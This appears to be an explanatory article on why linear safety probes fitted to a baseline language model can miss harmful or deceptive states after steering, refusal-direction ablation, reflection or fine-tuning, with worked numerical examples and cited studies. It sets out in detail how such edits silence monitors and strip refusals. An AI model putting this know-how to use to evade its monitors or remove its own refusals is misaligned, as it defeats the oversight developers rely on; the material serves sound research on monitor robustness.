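# Why linear probes trained on a baseline model can miss harmful states after its representations are edited

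## What a probe reads and what an edit changes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads the numbers inside a language model as it runs and flags states such as harmful intent or deception. Developers fit the probe on one version of the model, called the baseline, but the model usually changes later. If a customer fine-tunes it or a researcher removes a direction from its internal representations, the probe may stop flagging a state that the edited model still has.

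Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, measured a case of this. They took six open chat models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct among them, and fitted probes on each to tell harmful requests from benign ones. Then they fine-tuned the models on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. Llama had refused 92% to 96% of the requests in AdvBench, a standard set of harmful instructions. After the fine-tuning it refused none, and a separate safety classifier judged 94% to 98% of its answers unsafe. Lee and colleagues also ran the old probes, unchanged, on the edited models, with 200 harmful and 100 benign prompts. At several layers the probes got only about a third of the prompts right, which is what a classifier earns by calling every prompt benign. (The probe prompts came from a different dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, so the silent probe and the compliant answers belong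 to the same models but not to the same requests.)

### From activations to a score

A language model splits text into tokens, roughly word pieces, and passes them through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-3.1-8B). At each layer and token position, the model computes an activation h, a vector of several thousand numbers. Probes usually read the residual stream, which works like a running total. Each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result back. What an early layer adds therefore stays available to later layers unless a layer in between cancels it.

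To fit a probe, one needs activations with labels. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, wanted a detector of deception for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They took an existing set of paired prompts, which differ only in the instruction to pretend to be an honest person or a dishonest one, and inserted the same true statement as the model's reply to both. They ran the pairs through the model and recorded the residual stream after layer 22 of 80, at every token of the statement except the last five. Each vector got the label "honest" or "deceptive". Logistic regression, a standard fitting method, then found a list of weights w and an offset b that separate the two groups through the score

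w·h + b

where w·h means multiplying each number in h by its weight and adding up the products. A new response gets the average of the scores of its tokens. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared this method with a simpler one that needs no fitting at all: take the mean activation of the positive examples, subtract the mean of the negative ones, and use the difference as w.

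Either way, w is a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far an activation lies along it. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also rescaled the activations to zero mean and unit variance before fitting, and applied the same rescaling to new data. That rescaling is part of the probe, so a frozen probe, one applied unchanged to an edited model, keeps the old model's means and variances as well as the old w.

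### Threshold, recall, false-positive rate and AUROC

The probe flags a case when its score reaches a threshold. The activations whose score equals that threshold form the decision boundary, a flat surface at right angles to w.

Suppose a probe scores four harmful requests at 5, 4, 3 and 1, and five benign ones at 2, 0, −1, −2 and −3, and flags any request that scores 2 or higher. It flags three of the four harmful requests, a recall of 75%, and one of the five benign requests, a false-positive rate of 20%. These two rates are the probe's operating point.

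AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful case scores above a random benign one. The example has 4 × 5 = 20 such pairs, and the harmful request scores higher in 19 of them, so the AUROC is 0.95. The exception is the pair in which the harmful request scores 1 and the benign one scores 2. If an edit lowers every score by 4, the ordering and the AUROC stay the same, but the highest score is now 1. That is below the threshold of 2, so recall is zero.

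Something similar happened in Lee and colleagues' fine-tuned models. Across all six models and the four layers tested in each, the frozen probe's AUROC stayed between 0.750 and 0.995, so most of the probes would have seemed to work if judged by AUROC alone. But accuracy at the old threshold, on equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts, was 0.60 or less in 49 of 72 measurements.

Recall can also collapse on the baseline model, without any edit, because the threshold is fragile. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set their threshold so that the probe flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, and it then caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive ones. A probe fitted two layers later caught almost none of the deceptive responses in the two test sets where the model plays a trader hiding its use of inside information, although it still distinguished deceptive from honest responses reasonably well.

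### Why developers use probes

The main reason is cost. A second language model that reads every conversation can double the bill. The monitored model, by contrast, has already computed its activations by the time a probe needs them, and the only extra work is the probe's own small calculation. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, built probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and reported accuracy comparable to that of large language-model classifiers at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Their findings informed the probes that Google put into user-facing versions of Gemini. (Their best designs were more elaborate than w·h + b, though they read the same kind of activations.)

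*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system in which a linear probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger second stage, which combines a probe with a separate classifier model. In a trial on production traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with the 0.38% its predecessor had refused. Fortune (2026) reported that by February Anthropic was deploying probes that monitor Claude's internal activity as it writes.

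The drawback of this saving is that a probe depends on where one particular model represents things in its activation space, and an edit can move those representations. A classifier that reads text doesn't have this dependence, so it can still be used when a different model wrote the text.

### Kinds of edit

Some edits act on the activations while the model runs. Others change the weights, and the activations change as a consequence.

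- Steering adds a fixed vector v to the activations, so that h becomes h + αv, where α sets the strength. Bajwa and Poesio scaled their vectors so that α = 1 moves the average activation without a behaviour onto the average activation with it.
- Directional ablation removes the component of h along one direction. If r is a vector of length one, h becomes h − (r·h)r. The usual target is the refusal direction, the difference between mean activations on requests that the model refuses and requests that it answers. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports that ablating it increased harmful compliance in all four reasoning models tested. A model whose refusal direction somebody has removed is called abliterated.
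- Reflection subtracts that component twice, h − 2(r·h)r, so that it changes sign. The aim is to turn one value of a concept into its opposite, "true" into "false" for instance.
- Concept erasure transforms the activations so that no linear classifier can recover a concept from them. This is a stronger demand than ablation, since a concept can leave traces along many directions.
- Weight changes come from fine-tuning (further training on new data), from adapters such as LoRA, which train a small addition to the weights, and from quantisation, which stores the weights in fewer bits. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) covers twelve such updates, including 8-bit and 4-bit quantisation and several LoRA adapters. They have no one-line formula in h.

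A probe can still work after a model's representations are edited. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that, in four model families, probes for harmful requests kept a similar AUROC on two successors of each base model, even though the direction that encodes harmfulness had rotated by up to 35 degrees.

An edit's effect on a probe's score also depends on which layer the probe reads. If the probe reads the layer that an activation edit changes, one can calculate the new score from w and the edit. If it reads a later layer, the edit arrives through the residual stream mixed with whatever the layers in between wrote in response. Those layers are not linear, so one has to run the model to find the new score. Reading a later layer is probably the common case with steering, because the best layer for steering can come well before the best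 layer for detection, as Bajwa and Poesio found.

A probe at an earlier layer than the edit reads exactly the same activations as before for the same text, because information within one pass flows only from earlier layers to later ones. Lee and colleagues showed the same effect with a weight change when they fine-tuned Llama with layers 0 to 17 frozen. Those layers stayed identical bit for bit, yet refusal still fell to between 0% and 1%. A probe on any of them would give a prompt the same score in the fine-tuned model, which complies, as in the original, which refuses.

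### Three questions about an edited model

A claim that a probe survived an edit, or failed after one, can rest on any of three measurements.

1. Does the frozen probe fire? Keep w, b and the threshold, run the edited model on cases known to be harmful, and count the flags.
2. Is the information still in the activations? Fit a new probe, a refit probe, on labelled activations of the edited model and test it on other cases. A high AUROC from the frozen probe settles the matter too.
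3. Does the model still behave harmfully? Read what it writes.

For many of the probes that Lee and colleagues tested, the answers were no, yes and yes, but other combinations occur. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes a model that, after training to lower its probe scores, reinterpreted a harmful request and answered with a dessert recipe. A refit probe still gave its highest scores to the word "bomb", so the concept was in the activations even though the answer was harmless.

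A model can represent harm without acting on it. Lee and colleagues also fitted probes inside three base models that had not yet been trained to refuse. These separated harmful from benign prompts with an AUROC of 0.907 to 0.944, against 0.946 to 0.976 in the safety-trained versions. Most of what such a probe reads is therefore present before refusal training, and there is no strong reason to expect it to disappear when refusal is removed. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) provides similar evidence. Ablating the refusal direction cut refusal of harmful requests from 57.5% to zero in an OLMo model and from 100% to zero in a Qwen model, and roughly halved it in a Llama model. In all three, newly fitted probes for moral content scored a perfect 1.0 both before and after ablation. These scores rule out that the moral information vanished along with the refusals, though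 the margin between the classes could still have shrunk.

A refit probe can fail even when the information is still present. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) compares probes for truth across different prompts to the same model, with the probes fitted on trials involving an ally and tested on trials involving a rival. In the most extreme case, a refit probe and a frozen probe both scored 1.000 on the ally trials, but on the same rival trials the refit probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe scored 0.986. The frozen probe's score shows that the information was still there, and that the refit probe had learned something that pointed the wrong way on the rival trials.

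A missing refusal does not by itself show that a response is harmful. Lee and colleagues scored 91,090 responses to harmful requests for both explicit refusal and safety, and the two measures disagreed on about one in ten. In nearly all of these cases, the safety classifier rated the response safe even though it did not explicitly refuse.

### What the labels were

Whether a probe has missed a harmful state depends on which state its labels described. Kramár and colleagues labelled prompts, so their probes classify the user's request before the model has answered. Such a probe should flag a request for malware whether the model refuses or complies, and the correct classification stays the same after an edit that removes refusal. Cunningham and colleagues labelled whole exchanges, so the same request can count as harmless or harmful depending on the answer. Their probe has to classify a response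 while the model is still writing it, and an edit that changes the answers should also change what the probe flags.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues wanted their probe to detect intent. They trained it on true statements and varied only the instruction to act honestly or dishonestly, so the labels represent a disposition that no one can check from the text of the reply.

A probe can pick up something other than the state it is meant to detect. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues noticed that their probe often scored honest responses above the threshold when the scenario gave the model an occasion to lie, and they suspect that it partly detects the topic of deception. Probes for harmful requests have a similar weakness. On an independent set of prompts, the probes in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that only sounded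 harmful. On the prompts that Lee and colleagues used, a classifier based only on word counts reached an AUROC of 0.834 to 0.846, so a frozen probe that keeps an AUROC of 0.85 on those prompts after an edit may be detecting little more than vocabulary.

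## How shifts, ablations and rotations change the score

When a probe reads the edited layer, the formula for its new score depends on whether the edit is steering, ablation or rotation. An example with two numbers per activation is enough to compare them.

### A two-dimensional example

Suppose harmful activations scatter around the point (5, 1.5) and benign ones around (1, −1.5). Both groups form round, bell-shaped (Gaussian) clouds with a variance of 1 on each axis. The probe has w = (0.8, 0.6) and b = 0, and it flags scores of 2.4 or more. The mean scores are

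harmful: 0.8 × 5 + 0.6 × 1.5 = 4.9

benign: 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × (−1.5) = −0.1

so the class gap, the difference between these means, is 5, and the threshold lies halfway between them. Because w has length 1, the scores in each class have a standard deviation of 1, just as the activations do on each axis. The vector from the benign mean to the harmful mean is (4, 3), which is 5 times w. The probe therefore points straight from one cloud to the other, and for clouds of this shape no other direction separates them better.

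Let Φ(x) be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The harmful mean is 2.5 standard deviations above the threshold, so recall is Φ(2.5) = 0.994. The benign mean is equally far below the threshold, so the false-positive rate is 0.006.

The AUROC is the probability that a random harmful score exceeds a random benign one. The difference between the two scores has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of √2, because their variances add, so the AUROC is Φ(5/√2) = 0.9998. An appendix to *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* derives the general form, AUROC = Φ(d′/√2), where d′ is the class gap divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

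If a probe rescales its inputs, we can convert it to an equivalent probe on raw activations by dividing each weight by the standard deviation of its coordinate and adjusting b to match. The formulas below then apply to the new w.

### Steering adds the same number to every score

Steering replaces h with h + αv, so the score becomes

w·(h + αv) + b = s + α(w·v)

The extra term doesn't contain h, so it changes every score by the same amount. The differences between harmful and benign scores stay the same, so the AUROC cannot change, however the harmful and benign representations are distributed.

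A shift can still reduce recall if the threshold stays fixed. Steering by −4 along v = (1, 0) changes every score by −4 × 0.8 = −3.2. The harmful mean falls from 4.9 to 1.7, which is 0.7 below the threshold, and recall drops from 0.994 to Φ(−0.7) = 0.242. The AUROC is still 0.9998. Lowering the threshold by 3.2, to −0.8, would restore the original operating point.

With Bajwa and Poesio's scaling, v would be the whole class difference (4, 3), and w·v = 5. At α = −0.5, the harmful mean moves to the threshold and recall is 0.5. At α = −1, it moves to the original benign mean, so recall equals the original false-positive rate, 0.006. They tested strengths from −2 to 2, a range that includes both values.

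Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, demonstrated the effect on 1,200 simulated cases with a weaker probe. A large shift left the AUROC at 0.8037, but accuracy at the old threshold fell from 0.735 to 0.550, not far above the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

Only the part of v that lies along w changes the score. Steering by any amount along (0.6, −0.8) changes the activation but not the score, since 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. In a real model, the part along w can be a small fraction of the shift and still matter. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, fine-tuned Mistral-7B with LoRA adapters and measured how far the average benign activation moved, after dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation. After 25 steps on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, it had moved by 51 units. The cosine between that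 movement and the probe direction was only 0.041, but 51 × 0.041 is still about 2 units towards the harmful side. After 25 steps on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, the average had moved by 29 units with a cosine of −0.001, so it had barely moved along the probe direction. A shift with a cosine near zero can therefore still change the score if the shift is long enough.

### Ablation changes the gap, the spread and the location

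Directional ablation replaces h with h − (r·h)r, so the score becomes

s − (w·r)(r·h)

This time the extra term contains h, so the score changes by different amounts for different activations. The new score equals the one that a probe with weights w − (w·r)r would give to the original activations. In the example, ablating the first axis means r = (1, 0), so the effective weights are (0, 0.6) and the score depends only on the second coordinate.

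The mean harmful score is now 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9 and the mean benign score is −0.9, so the gap between them has shrunk from 5 to 1.8. The standard deviation has also shrunk, from 1 to 0.6. AUROC depends on the ratio of the gap to the standard deviation, which has fallen from 5 to 3. AUROC is therefore Φ(3/√2) = 0.983, so the two classes remain easy to tell apart.

Recall, however, is only 0.006, because the harmful mean has dropped to 0.9 while the threshold is still 2.4, a gap of 1.5/0.6 = 2.5 standard deviations. Most of this loss comes from the drop in the average score. Before the edit, the first coordinate averaged 3 over both classes and contributed 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 to the average score. Setting the coordinate to zero lowers the average score from 2.4 to 0, but the threshold was chosen for scores centred on 2.4.

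Ablating to the mean avoids this. Instead of zero, the edit sets the component along r to a chosen value c:

h − (r·h − c)r, with the score s − (w·r)(r·h − c)

Setting c to 3, the average over both classes, keeps the average score at 2.4. The harmful mean is 3.3 and the benign mean is 1.5, each 1.5 standard deviations from the threshold, so recall is Φ(1.5) = 0.933 and the false-positive rate is 0.067. The AUROC stays at 0.983 because changing c only adds a constant to every score.

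The effect of mean ablation depends on which mean is used. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, proposed ablating to the mean of examples without the behaviour, here c = 1. This leaves the benign mean score unchanged at −0.1 but lowers the harmful mean to 1.7, and recall is only 0.12. Such an edit moves harmful activations to the benign value along r, so a probe with a large weight on r will miss most of them.

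Marshall and colleagues rejected ablating to zero for a different reason. Real activations often lie far from the origin, and a component of zero need not mean that a behaviour is absent. An RWKV model (a recurrent network, not a transformer) produced nonsense when they ablated to zero, but wrote coherent text when they used their reference point instead.

How much the location changes depends on the model. *Centered Ablation* (Dang and Ngo, 2026) measured the cosine between last-layer activations and the refusal direction. In Llama-3.2-3B, it averaged −0.28 for benign prompts and 0.32 for harmful ones. These averages are roughly equally far from zero, so ablating to zero moves the two classes towards each other and should barely change the overall average. But the benign activations still move, and the ablation changed 44% of the model's answers to benign prompts.

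When w points along the class difference, as it does here, ablating r removes a share of the gap equal to the squared cosine of the angle between r and the class difference. For the first axis, that cosine is 0.8, so ablation removes 64% of the gap of 5 and leaves the 1.8 found above.

If r is the probe direction itself, a probe with a single w scores every activation at exactly b, so the AUROC is 0.5 and the probe flags either everything or nothing. *Refit the Probe* (2026) uses this edit to test how much a model's accuracy depends on a direction that a probe has found. A random r typically has little effect. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) notes that the squared cosine between a random direction and any fixed one averages 1/d in d dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, ablating a random direction would reduce a gap of 5 to about 4.999. So when an ablation noticeably damages a probe, the cause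 is the particular direction removed.

### Rotation shrinks the gap by the cosine of the angle

Fine-tuning can change the direction along which harmful and benign activations differ. Suppose it turns the class difference by an angle θ, and that the distance between the means, the spread and the midpoint all stay the same. The frozen probe sees only the part of the difference that still lies along w, so the gap becomes

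5 × cos θ

After a 60-degree rotation, the cosine is 0.5 and the gap between the class means is 2.5, so the AUROC is Φ(2.5/√2) = 0.961. The midpoint still scores 2.4, which is the threshold, so the harmful mean is 1.25 above the threshold and recall is 0.894. At 80 degrees, the gap is 0.87, the AUROC is 0.730 and recall is 0.668.

At 90 degrees the class difference is (−3, 4). The harmful mean lies at (1.5, 2) and the benign mean at (4.5, −2), and both score exactly 2.4:

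0.8 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.4

0.8 × 4.5 − 0.6 × 2 = 2.4

When a rotation leaves the harmful direction at 90 degrees to the probe's direction, the AUROC is 0.5 and the probe flags half of each class. Beyond 90 degrees, the cosine between the two directions is negative and the probe ranks benign cases above harmful ones. A reflection can also cause this reversal.

| Edit | Harmful mean | Benign mean | Standard deviation | AUROC | Recall | False-positive rate |
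|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 | −0.1 | 1 | 0.9998 | 0.994 | 0.006 |
| Steer by −4 along the first axis | 1.7 | −3.3 | 1 | 0.9998 | 0.242 | below 0.001 |
| Ablate the first axis to zero | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0.6 | 0.983 | 0.006 | below 0.001 |
| Ablate it to the overall mean, 3 | 3.3 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.983 | 0.933 | 0.067 |
| Ablate it to the benign mean, 1 | 1.7 | −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.983 | 0.122 | below 0.001 |
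| Rotate by 60° | 3.65 | 1.15 | 1 | 0.961 | 0.894 | 0.106 |
| Rotate by 80° | 2.83 | 1.97 | 1 | 0.730 | 0.668 | 0.332 |
| Rotate by 90° | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A refit probe would reach an AUROC of 0.9998 after any of the rotations, because the clouds are still 5 apart and only the direction between them has changed. It would do equally well after steering. After the ablation of the first axis, it could reach at most 0.983, which the frozen probe already reaches. The frozen probe's recall of 0.006 is therefore a poor measure of how much information the ablation removed.

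Small rotations barely reduce the score because the cosine of a small angle is close to 1. At 35 degrees it is 0.82, which leaves the example with a gap of 4.1 and an AUROC of 0.998. The real probes in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* started with weaker separation, so the formula predicts a larger drop in AUROC for them. In the reasoning model distilled from Llama-3.1-8B, a refit probe had an AUROC of 0.930. Converting that AUROC to a gap, multiplying by the cosine of 35 degrees and converting back gives about 0.886 for the frozen probe, compared with a measured value of 0.897.

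In all four distilled models, the frozen probe kept 88% to 98% of the separation, more than the 82% to 86% that the formula predicts from the cosines. This is possibly because part of the rotation was between directions to which the probe gives no weight. But four models is a small sample, and the instruction-tuned models kept more than predicted in some cases and less in others.

The example also assumes that the midpoint stays fixed. Rotating all the activations by 60 degrees about the origin instead moves the midpoint from (3, 0) to a position that depends on the direction of rotation. A clockwise rotation lowers the midpoint's score to −0.36 and recall to 0.07. An anticlockwise rotation raises the midpoint's score to 2.76, with a recall of 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 0.19. The AUROC is 0.961 in both cases. The angle between two directions therefore cannot predict a probe's operating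 point, even when it predicts the AUROC correctly.

### Where the assumptions fail

A shift preserves AUROC only if it is the same for every case. Suppose an edit lowers the scores of harmful activations by 3.2 and leaves benign ones unchanged. The gap between them then falls from 5 to 1.8, and the AUROC falls to 0.90. Shifts can differ between cases when a separate detector decides which requests to steer, or when a probe averages its scores over tokens and steering affects half the tokens of one response but all the tokens of another.

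Some methods choose a different steering strength for each case. *RAPTOR* (2026) adopts an existing rule that steers an activation along the probe direction just far enough to bring its score to a target. When used to remove a concept, the rule lowers every score above the target to the target itself. If the target is below the threshold, recall is zero and the cases that used to score highest are tied.

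The ablation figures assume round clouds of equal size. Suppose instead that the first axis had a standard deviation of 3 rather than 1, and the probe kept the same weights. The scores would then have a standard deviation of 2.47, and the AUROC would start at 0.92. Ablating the first axis to zero would raise the AUROC to 0.983, because the edit would remove more noise than signal. Recall would still fall to 0.006, so a rise in AUROC after an ablation is not evidence that the edit failed.

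Real updates often change both the mean and the spread of the scores. Shire and Kim tested how well these two changes explain a frozen probe's false-positive rate, using nine updates and seven layers for each. They shifted and rescaled the old benign scores to match the new mean and standard deviation. In 90% of the 63 cases, the resulting change in the rate was within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change, compared with 73% for shifting alone. In the 22 cases where the rate moved appreciably, shifting and rescaling came this close in 17 and shifting alone in 9, so a pure shift is a poor model of the updates that affect the rate most.

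Varshney separates the two effects by plotting the edited model's scores against the baseline scores for the same inputs and fitting a line. The line's slope stays at 1 under a pure shift. In the simulated data, shrinking the signal along the probe direction to 0.3 of its size lowered the slope to 0.45 and the AUROC from 0.804 to 0.670. A new threshold recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to a large shift, but at most 37% of the accuracy lost to shrinking.

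The bell-curve assumption matters most for strict thresholds. A threshold that flags 1% of benign prompts depends on the few highest benign scores, which a mean and standard deviation describe badly. When Shire and Kim added a fixed vector to all the activations, the AUROC necessarily stayed the same. But their estimate of the new false-positive rate was within a factor of 1.5 of the actual rate in only 66% of cases, and the misses all occurred when the vector lowered the scores. They had predicted that an unusually long upper tail would explain the misses, but the data did not support this.

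The formulas also require the probe to read the exact activations that the edit produces, and software can break this requirement without anyone noticing. *Refit the Probe* describes a case in Pythia, a family of open models, where the standard function for reading activations returned the last layer's activations after the model's final normalisation, while the ablation changed them before it.

Normalisation divides each activation by a measure of its own size, so a fixed shift no longer changes the score by a fixed amount. In the example, dividing by length gives the harmful mean a score of 4.9/5.22 = 0.94 and the benign mean a score of −0.06. After steering by −4 along the first axis, the harmful mean scores 1.7/1.80 = 0.94 and the benign mean −0.98. With normalisation, the edit that cut recall to 0.242 barely changes the harmful mean's score but lowers the benign mean's by 0.92.

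## Edits that only partly invert the decision boundary

An edit meant to turn a concept into its opposite, such as a reflection, could in principle reverse a probe perfectly, giving harmful cases the scores that benign cases used to get and vice versa. In the two-dimensional example, the mean score would fall from 4.9 to −0.1 for harmful cases and rise from −0.1 to 4.9 for benign ones. The probe would flag 0.6% of harmful cases and 99.4% of benign ones, with an AUROC of 0.0002.

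A full inversion like this is easy to notice because the monitor suddenly flags nearly every benign request. It is also easy to repair, since reversing the probe's sign so that it flags scores of 2.4 or less restores the old recall, false-positive rate and AUROC. A partial inversion is harder to deal with because it can leave the probe close to chance with either sign.

### One formula for ablation and reflection

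Ablation and reflection are both cases of the edit

h − k(r·h − c)r

where r and c are the direction and the reference value, as in mean ablation, and k is the dose. The edit multiplies the activation's distance from c, measured along r, by 1 − k. At k = 1 that distance is zero, which is ablation to c. At k = 2 the activation lands equally far away on the other side of c, which is a reflection.

The new score is s − k(w·r)(r·h − c). Let δ be the mean harmful activation minus the mean benign one, so that the class gap before the edit is w·δ. Averaging the new score over each class and subtracting gives the new gap:

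w·δ − k(w·r)(r·δ)

The reference value c cancels out, as it did for ablation. A full inversion needs a gap of −w·δ. A reflection produces this gap if r lies along w or δ, because (w·r)(r·δ) then equals w·δ. The edit mirrors every score when r lies along w, and it swaps the two class means when r lies along δ and c is halfway between the classes.

A reflection along most other directions doesn't fully reverse the gap, and one along a direction at right angles to w or δ doesn't change it. Reflecting along a direction between w and δ can reverse the gap and make it larger than it was. In the example, w and δ point the same way, so only a reflection along that direction fully inverts the probe.

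Which cases reach the threshold still depends on c. Reflecting the example along w with c = 2.4 gives the full inversion described above. With c = 0, the harmful mean scores −4.9 and the benign mean 0.1. The ranking is just as fully reversed, but both means are below the threshold, so the probe flags only about 1% of benign cases and no harmful ones.

### Reflecting the first axis

Now let r be the first axis, (1, 0), and let c be 3, the average over both classes. The first coordinates of the two means, 5 and 1, trade places, and the second coordinates stay as they were. The new mean scores are

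harmful: 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 1.5 = 1.7

benign: 0.8 × 5 + 0.6 × (−1.5) = 3.1

The edit changed the gap from 5 to −1.4, whereas full inversion would have made it −5. Before the edit, the first coordinate contributed 3.2 to the gap and the second contributed 1.8. The reflection changed the 3.2 to −3.2 but left the 1.8 unchanged.

Reflecting a round cloud doesn't change its spread, so the scores still have a standard deviation of 1. The AUROC is Φ(−1.4/√2) = 0.161. Recall is Φ(−0.7) = 0.242, and the false-positive rate is 0.758.

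Flipping the probe's sign raises the AUROC to 0.839, well short of the original 0.9998, because the flip reverses both weights when only the first needed reversing. Refitting the probe would give the direction (−0.8, 0.6) and restore the AUROC to 0.9998, as it does after a rotation. The class difference has in effect turned by 106 degrees, whereas a full inversion would turn it by 180.

For other doses the gap is 5 − 3.2k, which is zero at k = 5/3.2, or about 1.56.

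| Dose k | Harmful mean | Benign mean | Standard deviation | Frozen AUROC | Frozen recall | Sign-flipped AUROC | Refit AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9 | −0.1 | 1 | 0.9998 | 0.994 | 0.0002 | 0.9998 |
| 1 | 3.3 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.983 | 0.933 | 0.017 | 0.983 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 0.72 | 0.578 | 0.555 | 0.422 | 0.9998 |
| 1.56 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9998 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 3.1 | 1 | 0.161 | 0.242 | 0.839 | 0.9998 |
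| 3.125 | −0.1 | 4.9 | 1.80 | 0.025 | 0.083 | 0.975 | 0.9998 |

At a dose of k = 1.56, both class means score exactly 2.4 and the frozen probe performs at chance, even though the edit has erased no information. Anyone who knows r, c and k can undo the edit by dividing each activation's distance from c by 1 − k. This fails only at k = 1, where the distance is zero for every activation. That is the only dose that destroys information, yet the frozen probe still has an AUROC of 0.983 there.

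Raising the dose beyond 2 doesn't produce a full inversion either. At k = 3.125 the class means swap scores exactly, but the edit also stretches the clouds along the first axis, so the two classes' scores overlap more than they did before the edit.

### The best direction for detecting is not the best for changing

Developers choose w to detect a state, while whoever edits the model chooses r to change it. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested whether one direction can be best for both. They built a family of directions

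(Σ + λI)⁻¹δ

where Σ is the covariance of activations within each class and I is the identity matrix. For very large λ, the formula gives the direction of δ. For smaller λ, it puts less weight on directions along which cases of the same class differ widely, which generally helps to separate the classes.

One study used each direction as a probe and as a steering vector for truthfulness and sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. Stronger steering has more effect whatever the direction, so the study compared the steering vectors at strengths that changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount.

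The best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for δ. Steering worked best with directions much closer to δ. In a sweep over ten depths, the best steering direction was closer to δ than the best probing direction in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exception was an early layer of Llama, where steering along δ had almost no effect on truthfulness.

How much this matters depends on the concept. For truthfulness, a direction near the best probe shifted the model's preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as δ did. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as δ when the probe used whole reviews and the steering was applied to short prompts. When both used the same short prompts, a direction from the probe's end of the family steered only 22% to 54% as strongly as δ. Sadeghi and Becker computed their directions from a formula and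 didn't test harmful intent, so the result may not apply exactly to a trained safety probe.

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, offer a reason why a good probe can point in a direction that the model barely uses. They studied regression probes, which predict a number. Ordinary least squares gives each principal direction of the activations (the directions along which they vary independently) a weight of

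covariance with the target / variance along the direction

If the variance is tiny, even a small covariance produces a large weight. Ridge regression keeps such weights small by adding a constant to the denominator.

One experiment tested edits along probe directions in Llama-2-7B, using the birth years of named people. The component of one person's activation along the probe's direction was replaced with another person's, to see whether the model's predicted decade changed to match. With the least-squares probe, the squared error was 13.7, the same as with no edit. A ridge probe reduced it to 7.1, and a direction trained specifically to change the output reduced it to 6.4. Reflecting activations along the least-squares probe's direction would therefore fully invert that probe but would probably leave the model's answers much the same. An edit that does change the answers needs another direction,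 and is then likely to invert the probe only partly.

The gap formula gives −w·δ for every probe after a reflection along δ, but AUROC also depends on the spread of the scores, which the reflection can change. Suppose the first coordinate contains the signal plus noise, and the second contains only the same noise. A good probe subtracts the second coordinate from the first, which cancels the noise. Reflecting the first coordinate also reverses the sign of its noise, so the same subtraction doubles the noise.

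We can estimate the size of this effect if both classes are bell-shaped with the same covariance and the probe is the best linear one. A reflection along δ then changes the separation d′ to

−d′ / √(4(d′/m)² − 3)

where m is the separation that δ would achieve as a probe. For a probe with an AUROC of 0.96, and the range of 0.60 to 0.89 that Sadeghi and Becker measured for δ, the AUROC after the reflection would be between 0.45 and 0.22. A full inversion would give 0.04.

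### Concepts in several directions and doses that vary

An edit along one direction is also incomplete when a concept is spread over several directions. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) fitted deception probes to four Gemma 3 models with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, using only the top few principal components of the activations. The AUROC was 0.61 to 0.80 with one component and 0.91 to 0.99 with five.

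Kumar's results show that no single one of these components carries the whole signal, so an edit along one of them would probably reverse only part of the score. Kumar's conclusion that deception is not a single direction is stronger than the results support, because a logistic probe on the whole activation also has a single weight vector w, and it scored at least 0.998 in these models.

*Multi-Adapter Representation Interventions via Energy Calibration* (2026) cites evidence that models represent some concepts of time as circles rather than straight lines. A reflection barely moves points on the circle that are close to the mirror but moves distant ones a long way, so it changes some values of the concept more than others.

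The size of an edit can depend on the input. In *Householder Pseudo-Rotation*, Pham and Nguyen (2024) built a reflection from a probe's weights. Applying it to every activation would have fully inverted the probe, but they reflected only the activations that the probe classed as undesirable, such as untruthful ones. They then adjusted each of these by an angle that a small neural network predicted for it. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, this raised the accuracy of Llama-2-7B-Chat from 29.6% to 51.8%. A version without the predicted angle reached only 30.1%, which suggests that moving activations across the probe's boundary was not enough to change the answers.

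Reflecting every activation preserves all the information in the layer, but reflecting only the flagged ones can remove the information that separates harmful from benign cases. In the two-dimensional example, if an edit reflects only the activations that score 2.4 or more along w, the harmful cloud lands on top of the benign one, which has hardly moved. Recall falls to zero, and no probe, whether frozen, flipped or refit, can achieve an AUROC above 0.5.

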